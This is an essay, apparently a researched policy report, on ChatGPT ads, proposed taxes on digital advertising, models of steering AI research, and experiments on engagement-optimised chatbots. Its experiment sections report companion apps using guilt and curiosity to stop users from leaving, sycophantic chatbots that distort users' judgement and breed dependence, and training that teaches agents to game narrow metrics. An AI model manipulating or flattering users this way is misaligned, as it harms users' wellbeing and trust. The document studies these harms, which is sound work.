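OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the ads appear to logged-in adults who use the free plan or Go, the cheapest paid plan. More expensive plans have no ads, and free users can turn them off in exchange for fewer daily messages. The system selects ads using the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's earlier responses to ads.

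OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states that ads do not influence answers and that advertisers cannot see conversations. During its ad test, OpenAI also did not show ads to users it believed to be under 18 or alongside topics such as mental health. The company also promises, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," but this doesn't rule out pursuing more daily users, the goal in its 2025 memo. Outsiders also have trouble checking such promises. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* points out that users cannot inspect the training process to see whether it favours one product over another.

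How advertisers pay affects what OpenAI gains from a longer chat. OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that in most campaigns, advertisers now pay by the click or bid for outcomes such as purchases. Two minutes of conversation about buying a tent may therefore earn a dollar or more, while an hour about loneliness may earn nothing. Length can still help, because the system Osmundson describes in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) works out what a user wants from several turns of a conversation and then runs an auction among advertisers.

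Advertising is growing quickly but is still a small part of OpenAI's business. Ad sales reached an annualised rate of $1 billion by the end of August, meaning they would total $1 billion over a year at that pace. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) puts the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, which may have been a seasonal peak. If the rate rose steadily between these dates and stayed at $3 billion through December, ads would bring in roughly $0.9 billion in 2026, less than 3% of the about $35 billion in total revenue that OpenAI projects for the year. In April the company had expected $2.5 billion from ads, according to The Daily Upside.

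One reason for the shortfall may be that the ads do not yet work very well. *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a study by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze, who followed 1,898 online shops as OpenAI introduced ads country by country. In the United States, a visit from a ChatGPT ad brought a shop $0.89 in sales, compared with $2.45 for a visit from a Google search ad. At Google's rate of return, a click on a ChatGPT ad was worth about 26 cents, but the largest advertiser whose costs are public paid $1.72. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) also reports that advertising agencies have complained about poor results. OpenAI's announcement features a shop that earned three times what it spent, but one example chosen by the seller is weaker evidence than a study of many shops.

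Kaiser and Schulze also tested whether ads made ChatGPT less useful to shops that did not pay. They compared countries that had received ads with the European Union, which had none during the study, and used visits from Google searches to account for other changes in demand. Unpaid visits from ChatGPT fell by 6% to 8% after ads arrived. Those who still visited were as likely to buy as before.

The study puts ad revenue at about $1 a year per free user, while the computing power to serve that user costs about $5. These averages don't show whether one more message from a particular user loses money, but they suggest that advertising alone gives OpenAI little reason to prolong most free chats today. However, OpenAI's projections for 2030 imply about $40 of ad revenue per free user. Putting ads inside the answers could bring in more revenue, but it could also reduce trust in the answers. OpenAI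 says it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users.

Some of OpenAI's rivals are competing by keeping their products free of ads. Anthropic ran commercials during the 2026 Super Bowl that attacked advertising in chatbots. According to AIChief, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called them "dishonest" and replied that Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people, while OpenAI wants to offer free access. This competition gives people a choice without any new policy. But a company that voluntarily avoids ads can start selling them when advertising becomes more profitable, and Axios (2026) cites a forecast that advertising in generative AI will reach $100 billion worldwide by 2030.

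### Two proposed taxes

In *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) propose a flat 50% tax on a company's digital ad revenue above $500 million a year. It would begin with revenue earned in the United States and exempt subscriptions and other income. They argue that advertising rewards companies for provoking outrage and other strong emotions, and that AI will make this more profitable. The tax is meant to make companies change how they earn money, not to raise revenue. They expect companies would then put more effort into AI that helps workers and citizens.

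Paul Romer, in *Taxing Digital Advertising* (2021), is more concerned with the political power of the largest platforms. He would not tax the first $5 billion of a company's US digital ad revenue, but would then raise the rate in steps to more than 70% on revenue above $60 billion. Companies could reduce their tax by moving to subscriptions or splitting into smaller firms.

A company with $1 billion of US ad revenue would owe $250 million under Acemoglu and Johnson's plan, half of the $500 million above the threshold. It would owe nothing under Romer's. If only $600 million of its ad revenue came from the United States, it would owe $50 million under Acemoglu and Johnson's plan.

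| US digital ad revenue | Acemoglu and Johnson | Romer |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.25 billion | $0 |
| $6.7 billion | $3.1 billion | About $0.1 billion |
| $60 billion in one firm | $29.75 billion | About $22 billion |
| $60 billion split equally between two firms | $29.5 billion | About $10 billion |

Breaking up a $60 billion company would save $12 billion a year in tax under Romer's proposal, but only $0.25 billion under Acemoglu and Johnson's, which is nearly proportional to revenue. Acemoglu and Johnson see little benefit in breaking up Meta if the resulting companies all still sell ads. Their argument is persuasive for a policy aimed at engagement, because a small company funded by advertising has the same reason to keep people chatting as a large one, and Romer's plan would leave the small company untaxed.

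Both plans tax revenue because companies can move their reported profits to countries with low taxes. A revenue tax can also make extra chatbot messages unprofitable. In the example at the start of this section, 20 more messages brought in 3 cents and cost 2. A 50% tax on profit would leave the company half a cent, so it would still want those messages. If the 50% tax were on revenue instead, the company would keep 1.5 cents and lose half a cent after costs, so it would no longer want them. The effect is weaker on social media, where showing one more post costs very little.

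How strongly a company responds to the tax also depends on how much it relies on ads. Acemoglu and Johnson put advertising at more than 95% of Meta's revenue and under 10% of Amazon's. A tax could therefore greatly change the return on Meta's AI characters, since users' conversations with them help the company target ads. OpenAI would owe at most $200 million on $0.9 billion of ad revenue, or about 0.6% of its projected 2026 revenue. The tax alone is unlikely to change which products OpenAI develops.

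The tax might matter more for OpenAI's plans. If each of a billion free users brought in $40 a year, annual ad revenue would be $40 billion, and a worldwide version of the tax would take nearly half of it. In the general model, companies direct research toward expected profit, so passing the tax before they come to depend on ads could influence what they build for 2030. Acting early would also be easier politically than taxing an established business, though companies might not believe the tax would last.

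Companies could respond to a limit or tax on advertising in ways that do little for users. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models advertising and subscriptions on chatbot platforms, with a single provider that sets the quality, price and number of ads of each plan together. When the provider offers plans with some ads alongside ad-free ones, the middle plans are lower in quality than they would be if it relied on subscriptions alone. A legal limit on ads would lead the provider to revise all its plans, so whether users gained would depend on the new prices and quality as well as the number of ads. A tax would probably have similar effects.

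Companies might also replace ads with commissions on sales made through a chatbot. Commissions would reward recommendations that lead to purchases, much as ad auctions do. Lawmakers would have to specify whether commissions count as advertising.

A switch to subscriptions would not necessarily redirect research either. If ad-funded and subscription companions are close substitutes for the company's engineers, the engineers may keep working on memory and emotional attachment after the switch. Acemoglu and Johnson's hope for more useful AI depends on subscriptions rewarding different research, but they do not measure in their proposal whether subscriptions do this.

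### Digital taxes already in force

Governments have tried only much lower rates. Brookings' *What is a digital ad tax?* reports that Maryland passed the first state tax on digital advertising in 2021, and it took effect in 2022. It applies to companies with at least $1 million of digital ad revenue in the state and more than $100 million of revenue worldwide. The rate rises from 2.5% to 10% with a company's global revenue. The tax raised about $93 million in 2022 and $82.5 million in 2023.

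Maryland also tried to decide who would pay the tax by prohibiting companies from adding it to customers' bills as a separate fee or surcharge. In August 2025 a federal appeals court struck down this rule under the First Amendment because it restricted what companies could tell customers about the tax's effect on prices. The tax remained in force. More than a dozen companies have sued over it, and opponents argue that it violates a federal law against discriminatory taxes on internet services. The state replies that digital ads differ from newspaper ads because they target individuals and track their responses.

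Austria and Hungary tax online advertising, while Denmark's tax covers only streaming. Rates in the countries Brookings discusses range from 1.5% in Poland to 5% in Austria. Canada withdrew a planned 3% tax on digital services after President Trump threatened to end trade talks. Any country that adopted Acemoglu and Johnson's much higher rate could expect stronger pressure from the United States, since most of the companies affected are American.

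Brookings warns that platforms may pass these taxes on to advertisers, including small businesses, but does not estimate how much they have passed on. Even if platforms raised their prices, the tax would still discourage advertising unless advertisers kept buying nearly as many ads.

Brookings also names no company that moved from ads to subscriptions because of a digital tax. That absence is weak evidence against the larger proposals, because a company with a 5% tax still keeps 95 cents of each dollar of ad revenue, and few global platforms would redesign their business for one state or one small country. However, a revenue tax can take a much larger share of profit than of revenue. In a Tax Foundation example cited by Brookings, a company earning $15 of profit on $100 of revenue pays 20% of its profit under a 3% tax. A 50% tax on the same revenue would cost $50, more than three times the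 profit, so the company would have to raise prices, cut costs or stop relying on ads. Existing taxes provide no precedent for which of these it would choose.

### Free access and compulsive subscriptions

The most serious objection to an ad tax is that it could take useful services away from people who can't afford them. Some evidence suggests that users gain a lot from free services and lose little from the ads. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) used a nine-year experiment in which some Facebook users saw no ads. They asked 53,166 people how much they would need to be paid to give up Facebook. The median was about $32 a month, and the estimates were precise enough to show that ads reduced this value by less than 10%. Several of the paper's authors worked for Meta.

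That result measures how much people dislike seeing ads. It can't show how much they would gain if Facebook stopped designing its service around advertising, because people with and without ads used broadly the same service. The naive users described by Acemoglu and colleagues also might not take into account what they lose on products they wrongly thought would suit them.

A tax on digital advertising might reduce access to ChatGPT only slightly at first. If ads bring in $1 per free user and computing costs $5, other income already covers most of the cost, and the Acemoglu–Johnson tax would not apply to a free plan funded by subscriptions. But OpenAI might give free users fewer messages or a weaker model if it could no longer expect ad revenue to grow. A government could use the tax revenue to pay for access, though neither tax plan includes this.

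Subscriptions may also fail to make products less compulsive. Romer expects them to make companies compete on value, since customers can leave when a service isn't worth its price. His examples include Duolingo, a language-learning app that counts the days in a row people have practised to keep them coming back. That may help someone learn Spanish, but a companion chatbot can use similar methods to make a lonely person feel unable to cancel, and the company would owe no ad tax on the subscription fee.

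Paying also doesn't guarantee an ad-free service. ChatGPT Go subscribers pay $8 a month and still see ads. Among video services that offer plans both with and without ads, 46% of subscriptions in 2025 included ads, according to a market survey that Acemoglu and colleagues cite. An ad tax would make paid plans with ads less attractive to companies, but companies charging a flat fee would still profit from whatever keeps customers from cancelling, whether that is a better product or a stronger dependency.

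## Theoretical arguments against steering, and the replies

Governments might direct research worse than the market does, as Acemoglu accepts. Officials may not know which research will cause harm, and companies may lobby them to choose badly. AI research may not divide into fields that a policy could move researchers between, and companies or users may leave a country that adopts such a policy.

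### Predicting harm

*AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*, from the American think tank Economic Innovation Group (EIG), argues that officials cannot foresee where a technology will lead. It uses the laser as an example. In 1964, a few years after inventing the laser, Theodore Maiman called it "a solution seeking a problem". Lasers now scan barcodes and cut tissue in surgery.

EIG is mainly concerned with "so-so" technologies, which replace workers without raising productivity enough to create jobs elsewhere. A common example is the self-checkout till. To discourage such a technology, officials would have to predict whether people will work with it or lose their jobs to it, whether the firms that adopt it or their suppliers and customers will hire more people as a result, and which later inventions it will make possible.

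A policy on engagement needs fewer predictions, because companies already measure whether a feature keeps people talking and researchers can test whether those people end up worse off. But EIG's point about later inventions still applies, since the memory system that makes an AI companion hard to leave might also make an AI tutor better.

The economists Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus found a more general limit, in a paper whose abstract Marginal Revolution (2017) reprinted. In their model, companies race toward easy projects and cannot capture the full value of what they invent, so the market chooses the wrong research. To fully correct this, a policy would have to account for inventions that nobody makes. Patents and prizes do not, and they can leave society worse off than no policy. This is a reason to avoid badly designed prizes, but it is not a reason to trust the market's choice.

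### Liability after harm or restrictions before it

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, studied what a government should do when it does not know which technologies are harmful. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), scientists can work on technology A or technology B. Either could serve every industry, although some industries get more from A and others from B. Each technology has the same probability, p, of being harmful, and people can find out only by using it. If a share u of industries uses a technology for one period and no harm appears, the probability that it is harmful falls to

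p(1 − u) / (1 − pu).

Suppose p is 0.4. If half of all industries use the technology without trouble, the probability falls to 0.25, and if all of them do, it falls to zero. If only a tenth do, the probability is still 0.375, so regulators learn little from a small launch.

In this model, it can be right to put more research into a technology that has already caused harm. Suppose each advance adds 10 units of value to a technology, and a harmful technology does 14 units of damage. After one advance, a harmful technology does more harm than good (10 − 14 = −4), but after two it is worth using (20 − 14 = 6). Now suppose A has advanced once and proved harmful, while B has not advanced and has probability p of being harmful. A first advance in B would be worth 10 − 14p on average. If p is 0.2, that is 7.2, which is more than the 6 units A would be worth after a second advance, so B should get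 most of the scientists. If p is 0.4, it is only 4.4, so A should get most of them.

For companion chatbots, this reasoning suggests improving them until their benefits outweigh the harm. But the reasoning holds only if the harm stays at 14 as the product improves. Gans also considers harm that grows in proportion to quality. In that case, a technology that is not worth using at first never becomes worth using. This assumption seems to fit engagement-driven products better, because a companion that gets better at holding attention may also do more harm.

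Gans compares four policies, from worst to best:

- A ban on research stops a harmful technology from improving, but people go on using the existing version.
- A ban on use removes that version. It also rules out an improved one that might be worth its harm.
- A tax equal to the harm leaves room for improvement, because customers would pay a tax of 14 on something worth 20 but not on something worth 10.
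- Liability, which applies only after harm occurs, does as well as the tax or better, because companies also consider harm that is possible but that nobody has yet observed.

Liability does better than the tax partly because Gans assumes governments cannot tax a technology before they have evidence of harm. A tax on A then sends customers to B, which may be just as harmful. If a government could tax both technologies according to their expected harm, the tax would produce the best possible outcome, given one simplifying assumption about how research effort turns into advances. The ranking therefore reflects a judgement about what governments can do in practice.

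Liability has practical limits too. A company cannot pay more than it has, and Gans calls the ability to impose liability at all "a relatively optimistic practical assumption". Someone who became more isolated over two years of talking to a chatbot would struggle to prove that the chatbot caused it, so its maker might expect to pay for only a small part of the harm. If the damage in the example were above 20, even the improved technology would not be worth using, which would change the ranking and strengthen the case for a ban.

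### Slower adoption while evidence arrives

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector decides when to adopt a new technology that may prove harmful, while society learns about the risk over time. In their model, it is best to adopt the technology gradually, usually at an increasing pace.

When a technology's possible damage is large and proportional to its productivity, it is best to adopt the technology more slowly if technical progress is faster. Suppose a sector would gain 10 from a new AI tool, but the tool has a 25% chance of causing damage worth 60. The expected damage is 15, so adopting now means an expected loss of 5. If the tool becomes twice as productive, the gain rises to 20 and the expected damage to 30. The expected loss doubles to 10, which makes waiting for evidence more valuable.

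Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a rule applied equally to every sector helps but is generally not enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* summarises their tentative proposal as a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors. A uniform tax would treat an AI companion for children the same as a tool that checks invoices.

The two papers differ partly over how people learn about harm. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, evidence can arrive without anyone using the technology, so people can learn by waiting, whereas in Gans's main model they learn nothing by waiting. Harm from engagement-driven products falls between these cases. A randomised trial with a few thousand volunteers can reveal a great deal about a chatbot before most of the public has used it, because the trial's precision depends on the number of participants, not their share of the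 market. However, a month-long trial cannot reveal harm that takes years to develop.

Another difference is whether society can change course later. In Gans's model, scientists and customers switch technologies freely once they learn of a harm. His historical examples are mixed. Governments pushed industry away from leaded petrol and refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, but petrol cars and light-water nuclear reactors were much harder to replace because the alternatives had fallen behind. If users become attached to AI companions and companies build their businesses around them, acting later will be harder than Gans's model implies.

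Acemoglu and Gans debated this in October 2026. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), Acemoglu had blamed several AI failures on training that pursues narrow measures such as user approval, engagement and benchmark scores. He recommended measures that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined domains such as legal work. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), Gans called this "walls on use" and objected that it would discourage experimentation and leave it "in the hands of the few". He argued that most present uses of AI would never have emerged under such a policy. He preferred to manage the risks as they appear, as societies already do with flawed people. Gans acknowledged a bias because he is involved with All Day TA, an AI teaching assistant that a cautious regulator would probably have blocked.

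His objection is persuasive against a system in which companies need permission for each new use. It is weaker against a narrower rule, such as one that stops companies from training chatbots to increase return visits, because a start-up could still try any application it liked. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, recommends building the capacity to govern now, since governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early and lose the chance to act if they wait too long. For engagement-driven products, that could mean collecting usage data and funding long trials before deciding on a tax or a ban.

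### One model behind many products

In the two-technology formula, every scientist works in one field or the other, but the same base model can run both a tutor and a companion. Suppose 70 of a company's 100 researchers improve the base model, 20 work on companions and 10 work on tutoring. A subsidy for tutoring might move 10 researchers from companions to tutoring, but the work of the 70 on the base model would still help both products. A tax on the base model would slow development of the tutor as well as the companion.

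Shared research can still favour one field. Dugoua's *Directed Technological Change and General Purpose Technologies* uses patent data to show that clean technologies absorb more from AI and information technology than dirty ones do. Progress in base models would likewise favour AI companions over AI tutors if fluent conversation improved companions more. Companions could then gain ground without any researcher changing jobs.

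The products separate later, when companies train the base model for a purpose and add features such as memory. Training for one purpose can make a model worse for another, as happened with Meta's social model. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment* reports that further training to win engagement, sales or votes made language models less consistent with social values. These results favour policies aimed at the training objective, meaning whatever the company rewards the model for doing. Gans himself stresses that in machine learning "there is always a human choosing the objective function", and policy can change that person's incentives.

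Rules for a category of products would be easier to write but would not cover general assistants that become more like companions, as ChatGPT did. Acemoglu argues that companies adjust all of a model's weights when they train it for a new task, and he suspects that this distorts its behaviour on other tasks. If so, training for engagement in one product could affect others that use the same model. He suggests building specialised applications that use only some of a base model's abilities.

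Rules on training objectives have a different weakness. A company barred from rewarding its model for return visits could reward it for user satisfaction instead, and the model would flatter users about as much. Regulators would need access to training records and tests of the finished product to detect this.

Some safety problems, such as help with biological weapons, start in the base model and can reach every product built on it, so a policy for safer AI cannot target only products.

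### Lobbying and democratic control

Even officials who knew the best direction might not choose it. Training a leading AI model is so expensive that few companies can do it, and those companies understand the technology better than their regulators. EIG warns that the companies could use this advantage to shape rules that keep out competitors, especially if the policy's goals are hard to define. The goal of "products that leave people better off" is hard to define.

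Fixed compliance costs can favor large companies even without lobbying. If every chatbot maker has to pay $2 million for audits, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.02% of it, while one with $10 million spends 20%. An exemption for small companies would reduce this burden, but small companies can make harmful companion chatbots too.

How easily companies can capture a policy depends on its design. An official who awards subsidies case by case can favour a friend more easily than one who collects a tax at a published rate. The proposed tax on digital advertising, for example, would exempt small sellers by formula. Companies can still lobby over the formula or ask legislators for protection from lawsuits. They can also lobby against having any policy, so leaving the market alone does not remove their influence. *Regulation and Innovation*, a law article, argues that broad claims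 about whether regulation helps or harms innovation are futile, because the effect depends so much on the design of the rules and on how well market demand matches social value.

In the exchange with Gans, Acemoglu responds to the political problem by arguing that if AI will change jobs, politics and daily life, the public should decide its direction through democratic institutions. He rejects the claims that politics is too polarised, that citizens understand too little, and that competition and ethical company leaders provide enough discipline. Gans partly agrees. He writes that people in AI laboratories are imposing their choices on everyone else, and cites the historian Jill Lepore's complaint that Anthropic wrote a constitution for its AI without a public convention.

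Citizens can help shape AI policy without judging technical details. For example, they can decide whether companies should sell artificial friends to children, and leave experts to work out how to test for compliance. Well-organised companies may still have more influence over legislators than scattered users do.

*Directed technological change* (Susskind, 2025) divides the limitations of steering into technical, political and moral ones. A moral difficulty would remain even if officials were well informed and honest. Some adults enjoy talking to an AI companion for hours, and a majority may disapprove even if it does those adults no harm. A rule against engagement hooks that users did not ask for interferes less with their choices than a rule against companionship.

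### Moving abroad or to open-weight models

A company can avoid a national tax on research by moving its researchers abroad. A rule that applies to every product sold in the country is harder to avoid, because the company would have to give up its sales there.

One country's rule can therefore affect research elsewhere. If a country provides 40% of a companion maker's worldwide profit, a rule that halves profit there cuts the total by 20%. That weakens the company's reason to research companions anywhere. A small country's rule has much less effect, and its main choice may be whether to accept products designed for larger markets. Gans leaves international coordination for later research.

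Users could also leave a regulated companion for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, with no company to tax or sue. Whether a rule still reduces harm depends on how many people do this. Suppose a rule halves the harm from a companion, and users who leave switch to an unregulated one that is twice as harmful as the original. If 20 of 100 users leave, total harm falls by 20%. If 40 leave, it rises by 10%. In this example, the rule reduces total harm as long as fewer than a third of users leave.

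An open-weight companion is not necessarily engagement-driven. Optimising for engagement requires data on what keeps people talking, and someone who runs a model on a home computer need not send that data to anyone. But a foreign app built on the same model can collect it, and is much easier to use. Governments have some control over such apps through app stores and payment companies, but almost none over models people have already downloaded.

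Subsidies avoid much of this problem, since they give nobody a reason to leave. If a government pays for a good AI tutor and releases the weights, other countries can use it too. But people who prefer engagement-driven companions may ignore it.

### Compensation in place of steering

A government could also let technology develop without steering it and help the people it harms. EIG supports this approach with the history of the telephone. When AT&T introduced mechanical switches, many of the women who had connected calls by hand lost their jobs. Years later they were less likely to be working, and those who found new jobs tended to earn less. Younger women were not permanently worse off, because other employers hired them. The new switches also led to modern digital networks. EIG concludes that policy should support displaced workers rather than block the technology.

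Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, find a role for both steering and redistribution. In their model, whether an innovation is good for workers depends on how well it complements labour, how much the affected workers earn and how large a part labour plays in making the goods involved. Steering is more valuable where social safety nets are inefficient. As technology reduces the value of labour, the benefit of steering rises up to a threshold, after which it falls and redistribution becomes more important.

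For example, if a household earns $50,000, all from wages, steering that raises wages by 10% adds $5,000. If its wages have fallen to $5,000, the same percentage adds only $500, and direct payments can add far more.

Redistribution is a weaker substitute for steering when the harm is not a loss of income. A payment can replace some of a switchboard operator's wages more easily than it can make up for friendships a teenager never formed. Korinek and Stiglitz's threshold concerns steering to help workers. They also find that as labour loses economic value, steering should focus increasingly on human well-being instead of labour productivity.

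## Experiments on what engagement optimisation does to users

A tax on engagement, or a prize for products that improve people's lives, makes sense only if optimising for engagement leaves users worse off. A prize also needs a measure of benefit that companies can't easily game. Experiments on chatbots and social media provide evidence on both points.

### Tuning a companion for retention

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes an early example of training for engagement at Chai Research, which runs a companion app. Researchers counted a reply as engaging if the user wrote back, and trained a small reward model to predict this. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message and sent the one with the highest score.

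Adding a reward model to a chatbot lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30% in tests on groups of at least 10,000 new users. The gains grew with more training data and had not levelled off at 24 million examples, when conversations were 50% longer.

Irvine and colleagues reasoned that people talk longer with a chatbot they find captivating. They tracked conversation length, return visits, star ratings and how often users asked for a different reply. Like Meta's measures, these do not show whether users were better off.

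### Companions that resist a goodbye

Some companion apps try to stop people from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six apps in 1,200 conversations, using a language model to play a user who said goodbye after four exchanges. On five of the apps, 37% of replies to the goodbye used guilt, curiosity or another emotional tactic to delay the exit, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, never used these tactics. Its maker is a public benefit corporation focused on wellness, so a company's aims may affect its design, but one app is weak evidence.

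The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They asked 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and send a farewell, then showed each of them one of six replies. On average, people stayed for another 16 seconds after a plain goodbye, 42 seconds after a needy reply in which the chatbot claimed to exist only for the user, and 98 seconds after "before you go, I want to say one more thing".

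People's answers to a questionnaire linked the extra time to curiosity and many of the extra messages to anger. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in 75% of them the user repeated that they wanted to leave. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) calls such designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns" because they exploit people's impulse to build and maintain relationships.

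The tactics may also hurt the company. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others. A company that measured only session length would count these messages as a success, even if they later drove customers away.

### Flattery and judgement

Sycophancy can also bring users back. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or opposed them. After eight exchanges, those whose chatbot had taken their side rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the others did, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

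They still preferred the flattering chatbot. In a preprint of the same research, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated its answers 9% higher in quality and their own likelihood of using it again 13% higher. The "dependence" in the title refers to this kind of stated intention, which people reported after a single conversation. The researchers did not observe whether anyone used the chatbot again.

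The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of flattery. According to the preprint, the researchers instructed the opposing chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The difference between the groups therefore combines the effects of praise and criticism.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by including a neutral chatbot. The study followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks, during which most had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas. Those with a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people, and their emotional well-being did not differ measurably.

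The lower satisfaction seems to come from users comparing the people in their lives with the chatbot. Users of the neutral version rated those people 0.56 points higher than the AI on how understood they made them feel. With the sycophantic version, the gap was 0.13 points.

These experiments also suggest that some mild remedies would not work. When 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, so if users could pick a chatbot's personality, most would end up with a flattering one. Telling users that they are talking to an AI may not help either. Cheng and colleagues told some people that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a human, and flattery affected both groups' judgement about equally.

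### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

People can become attached to a chatbot even as they enjoy it less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to create versions ranging from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions and took a personal interest in the user. The researchers assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

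People initially rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but the gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Users of the relationship-seeking versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and they became about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. They did not find these versions more helpful. After a month, their emotional and social health was no better or worse than that of people who used the relationship-avoiding versions.

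Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning they liked the chatbot less over the month but felt sadder about leaving it. The researchers would expect one more person to show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The classification is based on survey answers and is not a clinical diagnosis.

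Engagement and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of warmth. At the highest setting, people found the chatbot less appealing and became less attached to it. A company that made its chatbot warmer until engagement stopped rising would therefore end up close to the version that creates the most attachment, even if it didn't intend to make anyone dependent.

### Loneliness and heavy use

Early experiments suggested that AI companions could relieve loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) tested a chatbot they had designed to be caring and friendly. According to a summary by Sasin, a business school, companions eased loneliness as much as contact with a person did.

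In a later, longer trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to different kinds of topics. People given the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those given text.

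Heavier users ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for where participants started on each measure. The link was strongest for emotional dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness. However, participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so someone who became lonelier for another reason might have turned to ChatGPT more. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

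The trial provides little evidence about the designs it did randomise. The March 2025 paper reported that voice users were slightly less lonely than text users who spent the same amount of time. But voice made people talk longer, so comparing users with equal time partly undoes the random assignment. The abstract on the MIT Media Lab's page for the study reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

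Other trials have compared chatbot use with something else. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with new university students, and *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises one that used word games as the comparison. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked French adults to talk with an AI every day about personal matters. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead had regular ChatGPT users give up AI assistants.

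| Trial | Participants | Length | What the researchers compared | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBC | 296 students | 2 weeks | Supportive chatbot, texting another student, or a one-sentence journal | Fell only among those texting a student |
| *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* | 183 people | 3 weeks | Companion chatbot or word games | No overall difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | More than 12,000 French adults | 4 weeks | Daily personal AI conversations or usual habits | Rose with the conversations |
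| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users | 2 weeks | No AI assistants for 14 days or for 1 day | Fell more in the 14-day group |

The clearest warning comes from the French trial (for its size, see Osmonbekov, 2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*), in which life satisfaction fell and depressive feelings increased. But participants used whichever AI tool they liked, so the trial tests personal conversations with AI in general and can't isolate the effect of engagement-driven design. In the word-game trial, the games were more habit-forming than the companion.

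In Zhao and colleagues' trial, loneliness fell slightly, by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group. A fall of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. People also saw others in person more often, without working measurably less, but their emotional state did not change. Some described asking friends or colleagues questions that they would otherwise have asked an AI. But everyone knew whether they had given up AI, so expectations may have influenced their answers.

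Of these users, 84% used ChatGPT most often for productivity. If their loneliness fell because they asked other people for help, removing engagement hooks from ChatGPT would not produce the same benefit. A very efficient assistant might replace even more conversations with colleagues.

The longer studies are observational. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a 12-month study in four English-speaking countries. Lonely adults were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and those who did tended to become lonelier.

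### Evidence from social media

Economists have studied social media for longer than chatbots, and some of their methods would work for both. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) paid some smartphone users to cut their social media use for a few weeks and gave others a tool for limiting their own screen time. Those who were paid still used the apps less after the payments ended, which suggests that use is partly a habit. Many of those given the tool chose to use it and spent less time on their phones. Someone with perfect self-control would not need such a tool, and *Digital Addiction* concludes that self-control problems cause a substantial part of social media use.

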